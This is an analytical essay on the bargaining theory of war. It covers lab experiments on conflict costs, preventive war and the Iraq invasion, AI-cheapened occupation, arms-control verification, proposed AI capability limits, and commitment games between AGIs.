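Fighting raises expected earnings when the chance of another round is above one third, and most students fought in those cases. The rate of fighting hardly rose when that chance increased from 0.5 to 0.75, although the gain from fighting grew from 15 points to 75. More than a quarter fought in the single-round game, where fighting reduced their expected earnings.

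The players in both experiments knew all the odds and costs, so private information about strength or the cost of fighting cannot explain why they fought.

### Experiments that change the cost of conflict

Tingley's experiment and McBride and Skaperdas's experiment both kept the cost of fighting fixed, so they cannot show how much a lower cost would matter, but their models make testable predictions. In Tingley's game with the longer future, a one-off cost would have to exceed about 1.3 points, more than six times the cost in the experiment, to give the declining player a reason to settle. That player would also do better to settle if occupation took more than 35 percent of the prize from the winner in every period. In McBride and Skaperdas's game with a continuation chance of 0.75, fighting would no longer be worthwhile if the winner had to spend 50 of the 100 points in each later round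 to hold the prize.

*The Costs of Conflict*, by Smith, Houser and colleagues, reports the closest existing test, an experiment with 108 students. Pairs of players competed for 100 experimental dollars a round, with a 0.75 chance of another round. Each player bought up to five units of arms, saw what the other had bought, and then chose to cooperate or fight. In one version, a fight permanently destroyed 10 dollars of the prize. In another, it destroyed 10 dollars for every unit of arms that either player had bought. Only the winner has any income from the prize after a fight, so the permanent loss works like an occupation cost. In the first version k is 0.1, and in the second it is about 0.6 at the average level of arming.

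Students chose to fight 72.4 percent of the time in the first version and 37.5 percent in the second. This is good evidence that people respond to a lasting loss in the value of victory. It is less clear how they would respond to k alone, because players in the second version could also make a fight more destructive by arming themselves.

Smith and colleagues also tripled the price of arms in the second version, and the rate of fighting rose from 37.5 to 55 percent. Expensive arms made peace more costly, and because students bought fewer of them, a fight also did less damage. However, the experimenters counted any loss in a match as zero, which made gambling safer, and losses were common when arms were expensive.

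People who resist an occupier also raise its costs, but a loser who cares only about money gains nothing by destroying what the winner is about to take. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) tested whether such destruction could still deter attacks. Student participants divided an endowment between producing and fighting, and the winner could take the loser's output. In some versions, the loser could destroy the output first. When students met a new opponent each time, this option could reduce what they spent on fighting.

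The effect is limited because players also fight to protect their own output. If both expect the loser to destroy half of what is left, the model predicts that they will spend 43 percent of their endowment on fighting instead of 50 percent. When destruction was impossible, students spent 63 percent, and winners took 98 percent of what they could.

Lacomba and colleagues also found that a longer relationship can reduce fighting. In the version without destruction, students who faced the same opponent ten times spent only 38 percent on fighting, and 13 of the 38 pairs reached a lasting peace. Unlike in McBride and Skaperdas's game, the loser recovered fully before the next round, so nobody could win a permanent advantage. A longer future makes fighting attractive only when one victory changes what happens afterwards, as a conquest does.

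### What student subjects can show

A fight in Tingley's game cost each student 20 cents, so the rejection rate of 63 percent is not a reasonable estimate of how often declining states start wars. The experiments are more useful for comparing one version of a game with another. If students who knew all the odds had ignored the length of the future, there would have been little reason to expect leaders to respond to it in much messier conditions.

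Tingley suggests that military officers might respond differently, and that people with more experience of shifting power might learn the game faster. Leaders also have advisers and more time to think. But they answer to voters or rivals, may not suffer the losses themselves, and may hate their enemy. The experimenters described the games in neutral language, which removed most of these influences.

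The experimenters also told the students exactly what a fight would cost. A government has to estimate this, and its estimate may be wrong.

### Preventive war when arming is hidden

In Fearon's and Powell's models, power shifts by itself, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a government's decision to arm. A weapons programme uses resources now and produces weapons only later. If a rival can see the programme and would rather fight than let it succeed, the threat of attack deters the first state from starting. If the rival would rather accept the new weapons than fight, the first state may arm, but there is still no war. So when arming is fully visible, peace holds however large the shift would be.

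War becomes possible when a state might arm in secret. Its rival may attack without proof, because the weapons may be ready by the time it has proof. War becomes more likely as the rival becomes less sure of detecting a weapons programme, and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the cost of preventing it.

In a simplified version of the theory, the expected loss from occupation affects how likely a weapons programme must be before a state should attack. Suppose that state A would lose 0.2 of the prize if state B secretly acquired the weapons, and that a war would certainly stop the programme. If A expects a net loss of 0.02 from the fighting and 0.10 from the occupation, it should attack only if the chance that the programme exists is above 0.12 ÷ 0.2, or 60 percent. If A expects no loss from the occupation, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

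If A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is arming, A therefore keeps the peace when occupation is expensive and attacks when it is cheap, with a 70 percent chance of finding no weapons programme. In a reply to Debs and Monteiro on the blog Duck of Minerva, Lake says their model implies that a lower cost of war makes preventive war more likely, and also more likely to be a mistake. A state that knows its rival will attack on slight suspicion has more reason not to arm, but it may be unable to prove that it hasn't armed.

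### Two readings of the Iraq War

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) apply the theory to the 2003 invasion. They argue that the United States attacked mainly to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would have protected Saddam Hussein from any later attempt to overthrow him. The 1991 Gulf War suggested that defeating Iraq would be fairly cheap, and American leaders expected a preventive war to cost orders of magnitude less than deterring a nuclear-armed Iraq.

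The attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing of the Iraq War, because they made American leaders trust their intelligence agencies less and fear the consequences of missing a threat more. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly wanted to treat even a one percent chance of a catastrophic threat as a certainty. Saddam let weapons inspectors return after nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous, and the United States demanded proof that Iraq had disarmed. After the invasion, it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

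Debs and Monteiro also use the theory to explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. North Korea could have done terrible damage to American allies with conventional weapons, so a preventive war would have been costly. North Korea also stood to gain less from nuclear weapons, because the United States already had few good options against it. The comparison supports the claim that expected costs matter, but it cannot separate the costs of occupation from the costs of fighting.

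Lake agrees about North Korea and the effect of September 2001, but thinks the rationalist account leaves out too much. In Lake's view, leaders in both Washington and Baghdad deluded themselves. The Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons and ignored evidence that it had stopped. Saddam misjudged American resolve and deliberately kept his weapons programmes unclear, even when war was close. He wanted to deter Iran and Iraq's own Shia majority, but the signals he sent them made it harder to reassure the United States.

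Debs and Monteiro reply that American officials were not certain that Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. They accept that misperceptions shaped events but deny that they were necessary for the war. Many American politicians outside the administration supported the invasion, and historians still debate whether Al Gore would have ordered it as president. Debs and Monteiro also reject the choice between a commitment problem and an information problem. Saddam could not commit himself to staying disarmed, and this mattered because the United States could not be sure of detecting rearmament.

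In their reply, Debs and Monteiro say little about the Lake objection that matters most here, that the Bush administration ignored the cost of governing Iraq. Lake suspects that the neglect was partly deliberate, since a realistic estimate would have reduced public support for the war. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a low expected cost makes preventive war more likely, but the theory does not explain why the administration expected the cost to be so low.

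An accurate estimate of the invasion's cost might not have prevented the war. Suppose the administration thought a nuclear Iraq would be 100 times as costly as an invasion. It would then attack if it put the chance that Iraq was arming above 1 percent. If the invasion really cost ten times the estimate, that threshold should have been 10 percent, and officials who thought an Iraqi programme likely would still have attacked. But if they thought a nuclear Iraq would be only ten times as costly as the estimated invasion, the same correction would have raised the threshold from 10 to 100 percent, and suspicion alone could not have justified war. Nobody in the administration is known to have made such a calculation, so it is uncertain how much the mistake mattered. Lake's point about public support gives some reason to think it mattered even in the first case.

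### How many soldiers Iraq would need

American officials disagreed openly before the war about how many troops the occupation would need. On 25 February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that the occupation would take "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers." Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told a House committee that such estimates were far too high. He found it hard to imagine that keeping order after the war would take more troops than winning it.

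Wolfowitz's view guided the planning. In May 2003 the Pentagon still hoped to reduce its force to two American divisions, plus a third division from an ally it had not yet found. Instead, the number of American troops peaked at about 170,000 in late 2007, somewhat more than in the months after the invasion. By then there were also more than 400,000 Iraqi soldiers and police.

Iraq had about 27 million people, so the American force came to roughly six soldiers per thousand inhabitants and the combined force to about 21, close to the planners' rule of 20. Shinseki's figure of several hundred thousand was too high if it referred only to Americans, because the United States never sent that many soldiers. But it was a much better estimate than Wolfowitz's of the total force needed to control the country.

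The optimists had reasons to expect a cheap occupation. In July 2003 Wolfowitz named three things that had gone worse than the Pentagon expected: Iraqi army units had not come over to the American side, the police had to be rebuilt, and remnants of Saddam's party kept fighting. In effect, the planners had assumed that the United States would take over a working state, as Germany did in France in 1940. Because it did not, American soldiers had to do much of the state's work themselves. The planners also underestimated Iraqi nationalism, as one official admitted ten days into the war.

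### When the belief in cheap occupation is false

Governments decide whether to go to war based on the costs they expect. If A's leaders wrongly believe that machines can hold a conquered country cheaply, they will reject the same offers they would reject if the belief were true.

Suppose A's advisers think the machines are equally likely to work, making k 0.1, or largely fail, making k 0.7. The average k is 0.4. With a 0.8 chance of victory and fighting costs of 0.05 for each side, A should accept any share above 0.43. B will concede up to 0.85, so the bargaining range is 0.42 wide. If A's leaders listen only to the optimistic advisers, they will accept nothing below 0.67, and the range narrows by more than half, to 0.18, even though the machines are no better than before.

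B could try to correct A's mistake, for example by showing how its people would disable patrol robots. But the demonstration would help A fix the weakness, much as Japan would have spoiled its 1904 war plan by revealing it. If B cannot convince A that it is too optimistic, B has to accept a worse settlement or fight.

Mistakes about occupation are also harder to discover in advance than mistakes about fighting. An army can test a combat drone on a firing range and study how similar drones perform in other countries' wars, but it cannot fully test a robot garrison until it controls a hostile city. A government whose own police have used facial recognition successfully might expect it to work as well abroad, and so repeat the 2003 mistake of assuming that a working administration would be in place.

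Uncertainty can make an attack more attractive even to leaders who estimate the odds correctly, if they think they can leave when the occupation goes badly. Suppose there is an even chance that occupation will be free or will cost twice what the territory yields. A government that had to stay would expect k to be 1 and would gain nothing from war. But if it can leave after a year, with δ = 0.95, it loses only 0.05 of the prize when the occupation fails. Its war payoff is then 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.05) − 0.05 = 0.33, so it can credibly demand a third of the prize.

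Ending an occupation is rarely easy. American leaders knew within months that Iraq was going badly, but withdrawing would have meant admitting failure and perhaps leaving a civil war behind, and the troops stayed until 2011. A government that relied on machines would suffer fewer casualties and so face less pressure to reconsider, and it might take even longer to admit that the occupation had failed.

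Leaders can also overestimate the cost of occupation. A government that remembers Iraq may expect any occupation to be ruinous and keep settling disputes even after machines have made conquest cheap. This caution would probably last only until another country used machines to occupy hostile territory at little cost.

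## Whether agreements can hold when conquest is cheap

If occupation becomes cheap, something else has to keep rivals to their promises. The example of shifting power can show how much each remedy would help. The declining side, A, would win a war with probability 0.7 now but 0.5 from next year on. The discount factor δ is 0.95, and a war costs each side half a year's income from the prize. If A would keep the whole surplus in later bargaining, war is certain when the occupation cost k is below 0.11.

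### Paying the declining side now

The rising side, B, cannot always prevent a war with this year's income alone. Powell had noted in passing that capital markets or foreign aid would ease the problem. In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang let B borrow from outside lenders and pass the money to its rival. In their example, which uses the same figures as here, B could secure about nine years' income by force after the shift, so in principle it could borrow nine times what it can offer today.

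A peaceful settlement needs a much smaller loan. The table gives it in years of income from the whole prize.

| k | If A keeps the whole later surplus | If B sets all the later terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | none | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | none | 1.2 |

A loan could always prevent the war if B always repaid and the interest rate only matched the rate at which B discounts the future (about 5.3 percent here), but lenders usually want a higher rate. In the first case in the table, with thirty years to repay, B would rather fight now than borrow at more than about 8.6 percent.

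Krainin and colleagues prove that borrowing raises the size of the shift in power needed to cause war, but that large enough shifts still cause it because of interest and the risk of default. If B has a one in five chance of growing more powerful, and can repay only if it does, lenders have to demand five times as much in return. An unlikely but extreme shift is therefore harder to finance than a likelier, smaller one with the same average size. Their example is a nuclear weapons programme, and a project to build superintelligence would fit at least as well.

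The loan also has to come from someone other than A, because B's promise to repay A would be no more credible than its promise to share the prize. A third country that B might one day fight would face much the same problem. Lenders outside the conflict have to rely on B's wish to borrow again, and a state that expected AI to make it permanently dominant might not care whether it could.

The evidence for the theory is thin. Governments borrow for many purposes at once, so no one can identify which loan paid for a particular peace. Krainin and colleagues suggest checking whether war is more common when interest rates are high. They note that American lending to Europe fell from $598 million in 1928 to $142 million in 1929, but Europe had many other problems over the following decade that could also have led to war.

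### Punishment by other countries

The United Nations Charter has forbidden conquest since 1945, and other countries have sometimes punished it, with war against Iraq in 1991 and sanctions against Russia since 2014. Sanctions that last as long as the occupation work like k, because the conqueror bears them every year it stays. If they would cost any conqueror 30 percent of the prize's value, war is no longer certain in the example, even if the garrison is free. The sanctions make an attack by A less profitable now and weaken the threats B could make later. But if B could set all the later terms, the threshold for k would be 0.77, and these sanctions would not be enough.

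Sanctions also have to last. If other countries lifted them after five years, those years would carry only 23 percent of the weight, and the sanctions would add about 0.07 to k instead of 0.3. That is below the threshold of 0.11. The threat of sanctions therefore has its own commitment problem, because the countries that impose them lose trade and have less and less reason to keep them in place once a conquest looks permanent.

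Strong states have to do most of the work of enforcing the norm against conquest, and until now they have given up little by obeying it themselves. On Coe and Markowitz's estimates, the United States would have lost money by conquering the Persian Gulf's oil and gas in 2003. In one of the earlier AI cases, where military prowess far outpaces civilian productivity, the same conquest could earn it $16 billion a year. The norm would then require the strongest state to forgo a profitable conquest and to punish other states for conquests that profit them.

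A strong state might still support the norm. Suppose conquests by its rivals would cost it $30 billion a year. The norm would be worth more than the $16 billion if it prevented all of those conquests, but not if it prevented only a third. So a strong state's support depends on whether it expects others to obey, and it could change its mind after one or two unpunished conquests. Small states would want the norm more than ever, but they can't enforce it against a country with the best machines. The first serious breach would probably come from a strong state claiming an exception for itself.

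### Making conquest costly again

Nuclear weapons raise the cost of fighting, f, and can raise it enough to make the other terms irrelevant. Suppose an invasion has a 5 percent chance of provoking nuclear retaliation, which would do A damage equal to twenty times the value of the prize. The expected loss equals the value of the whole prize, so A gains nothing by attacking even if it is sure to win and can hold the territory without any occupation costs. A shift in conventional strength then matters much less, because neither side has a credible threat to invade.

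Nuclear deterrence protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally who does. It is also weak against small seizures. Few governments would start a nuclear war over one border district, so A could take the territory piece by piece. A country that tries to acquire nuclear weapons also causes the kind of sudden shift in power that may provoke an attack, as American fears about Iraq did in 2003.

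A defender without nuclear weapons could threaten to disable what the invader wants. During the Second World War, Switzerland prepared to demolish its Alpine rail tunnels, so a German invasion might have cut one of Germany's own routes to Italy. In the example with free occupation, war is no longer certain if B can disable 18 percent of the value that A would seize, or if A can disable 27 percent of what B might seize later. If B could set all the later terms, it would need to be able to disable about three quarters of what A would seize. Data centres and chip factories suit this defence much better than mines do.

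The threat of self-sabotage may not be credible, since a defeated government gains little from wrecking its country's industry and may hope to get it back. Automating the sabotage would solve this, but an attacker could try to disable the system first, and a false alarm could destroy a healthy industry. Self-sabotage also deters only seizure, not a preventive strike, because an attacker who just wants to stop a rival's AI would be glad to see the data centres wrecked.

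### Why arms limits are hard to inspect

A and B could also agree to limit the shift. If occupation is free and A would keep the later surplus, war is certain unless B's chance of winning next year, now 0.30, stays at or below 0.37. With k at 0.1, that chance could rise to 0.49. The cheaper occupation is, the stricter the limit has to be, and the smaller the violations A must be able to detect. B may accept a limit if A offers it better terms, since both would save the costs of a war.

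Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit arms, even though military budgets take more than 2 percent of the world's output. They think the usual explanation, that states would cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time. But inspectors looking for banned weapons also see where the permitted ones are, how good they are and how well the state guards them. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing enough to help the other side win a war.

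In their model, B can secretly fund a weapons programme that may or may not succeed in a given period. A may detect the programme, and is more likely to if B admits inspectors. B complies if the reward it would lose if caught outweighs what it could gain by cheating. A complies if what it learns from inspections does not make war more attractive than the deal. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapons were.

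Cheap occupation makes both conditions harder to meet. In the earlier example, the stronger side, A, wins with probability 0.8, and fighting costs each side 0.05. B's secret programme costs 0.01 of the prize a year and has a one-in-five chance of success each year. Success would raise B's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.7. If A would attack without a deal and δ = 0.95, Coe and Vaynman's conditions give the following limits.

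| k_A | Yearly chance of detection needed | Most that inspections may add to A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | no limit |
| 0.1 | 37% | 10 percentage points |
| 0 | 87% | 1 percentage point |

The detection figures are minimums because they assume that inspections reveal nothing else. The reward for compliance comes from the costs saved by avoiding war, and there is less to share when occupation is free. A is also closer to preferring war in that case, so a small piece of military intelligence can be enough to change its decision. A deal that would be fairly easy to verify at k_A = 0.3 would, at k_A = 0, need inspectors who detect violations almost perfectly and learn almost nothing else.

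The history Coe and Vaynman examine fits the argument well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are easy for spies to count. They could not agree on aircraft or armies, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and only inspectors could have told the difference. The British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might show that some of its stocks had fallen dangerously low.

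Iraq is the most telling case. Lake thinks Saddam Hussein was partly trying to deter Iran, but Coe and Vaynman, citing Gregory Koblentz's research, say there is no evidence for this. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq therefore had a good reason to keep inspectors out even though it had no weapons programmes left to hide.

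Better inspection methods can detect cheating while exposing fewer secrets. In the 1980s the United States first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles relied partly on a factory sensor that detected whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the others. Satellites had earlier made some agreements possible without inspectors. A neutral inspector could also help if both sides trusted it to report cheating and keep everything else secret.

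### Limits on AI capability

Several proposals for limiting or controlling AI appeared within about a week in late November 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would need safeguards in place before each step up, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a shared measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

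Limits like these would reduce the danger of preventive war only if they applied to both rivals' laboratories. If American companies alone slowed down, China would catch up sooner, and the United States might become the declining side. A limit on both would make the shift in power smaller, as the model requires.

Perplexity is hard to inspect, more like the aircraft of the 1920s than the battleships, because nobody can observe it from outside. A foreign inspector would have to run the model or trust the laboratory's own test, and would still not know whether a better model existed elsewhere. Running a rival's best model would also teach the inspector a good deal about what that model can do.

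Computing power is easier to monitor because data centres are big and use a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. The same chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the army, so records detailed enough to prove compliance could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better AI analysis would catch more violations, but it would also extract more secrets from the same records, so better monitoring might make agreement less likely.

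Computing power is also an imperfect stand-in for capability. A more efficient training method could produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent, without exceeding the limit. Daley wants monitoring designed so that the inspected country can check exactly what information leaves the site, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. A country that expects a lasting monopoly on advanced AI has no reason to join an agreement. In the bargaining model, the largest shifts in power are the ones an agreement most needs to prevent, but they also tempt the leader most to stay out.

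Britain has proposed a broader agreement, with Prime Minister Andy Burnham calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact, planned for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Those checks would have to work with weak tools, since Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

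The compact would do little as arms control. A government could keep people in charge of every system it owned and still gain a decisive military lead. Safety checks might slow the shift a little by delaying new models. Incident reports would face the Admiralty's problem, because an account of how a military system failed is useful to an enemy. Governments could much more easily report failures of civilian systems, which could still help safety, but those reports would reassure a rival only about the systems it feared least.

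### Whether AI systems could make better promises

Nobody can inspect a government to find out what it will do next year. AI systems might be easier to predict, because another system could read their code. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers when research could help prevent conflict between AGIs. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the same series, Clifton suggests that an AGI could let its rivals inspect copies of it until they understood its commitments.

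DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, work out how such an inspection could avoid Coe and Vaynman's problem. In their example, country 1 does not know whether country 2 is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who measured its strength would find the weak point too, and country 1 could then attack there. A strong country 2 therefore refuses inspection, which may lead to a war that proof of its strength would have prevented.

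The solution is conditional disclosure. Each side hands its decisions to a program that reveals that side's secrets only if the other side's program will do the same and then keep to an agreed settlement. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could get while being punished. This includes every such outcome that wastes nothing, so with these programs private information need not cause war.

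Two such programs could wait for each other forever, since each needs the other's decision before making its own. To prevent this, each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1 percent, cheating gains at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

All this depends on an inspection both sides can trust. A state could show its rival one program and run another. The code might also reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both systems in a secure box, where they could read each other's code and report only the agreed results. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. But somebody has to build the box, and each side would have to be sure the other had not tampered with it. A system trained by one laboratory may also be unable to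 read commitments encoded in another laboratory's neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system or human institution has the abilities their result requires.

Another problem is that a system acting for a state can make commitments only as reliable as its control over the army. If ministers can overrule it once their country is stronger, the rival faces the same commitment problem as before. Preventing this would mean giving machines final authority over war, which Burnham and OpenAI want to rule out, so human control may conflict with unbreakable commitments.

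### Merger and clashing commitments

Two AGIs might go further and merge by building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". In the shifting-power example, the successor could give A 0.7 of the income every year and B 0.3. Both prefer this to war now, and neither has to fear later bargaining, because neither keeps forces of its own that it could use to reopen the question. A merger removes the shift in power instead of making war more expensive, so it would work even if occupation were free. States have occasionally done something similar, as when England and Scotland united in 1707.

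The handover is the dangerous period, because a side that gives up its forces first is exposed to attack, and both sides need to verify a successor that may be more complex than they are. Clifton also points out that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they could design a trustworthy successor. Becoming transparent also takes time, so a system that did so might fall behind a rival that did not. These pressures would be worst when AI was advancing fastest, which is also when power would shift most.

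A greater ability to make commitments can cause conflict. Suppose that in Fearon's $100 game one player commits to accepting no less than $60 and the other, at the same time, commits to no less than $50. Each may have made a sensible guess about the other, but the demands add up to $110, so they fight. Credibility and openness can't help afterwards, because both players are already bound by their commitments.

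A narrow bargaining range leaves less room for such mistakes. In the earlier example with p = 0.8, suppose A commits to accepting no less than its war payoff but overestimates that payoff by 0.15. At k_A = 0.5, A demands 0.50, and B can still agree because it would concede up to 0.85. If occupation is free, A demands 0.90 and there is a war. A government that had made no commitment could discover its error and back down.

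Credible commitments can also make threats more attractive. Clifton warns that a modest improvement in credibility could lead to more threats and greater losses overall, even if perfect credibility and openness would prevent conflicts caused by secrets or broken promises. One safeguard is a commitment with a fallback, so that two systems whose demands clash bargain again before they fight. Another is to design an AI to treat a threat of something harmless, such as running a simulation of clouds, as seriously as a threat against the people it serves. An opponent could then use the harmless threat just as effectively, and carrying it out would do little damage. Developers would have to build in these safeguards before the systems began making commitments, and a race to commit first gives the systems a reason not to wait.
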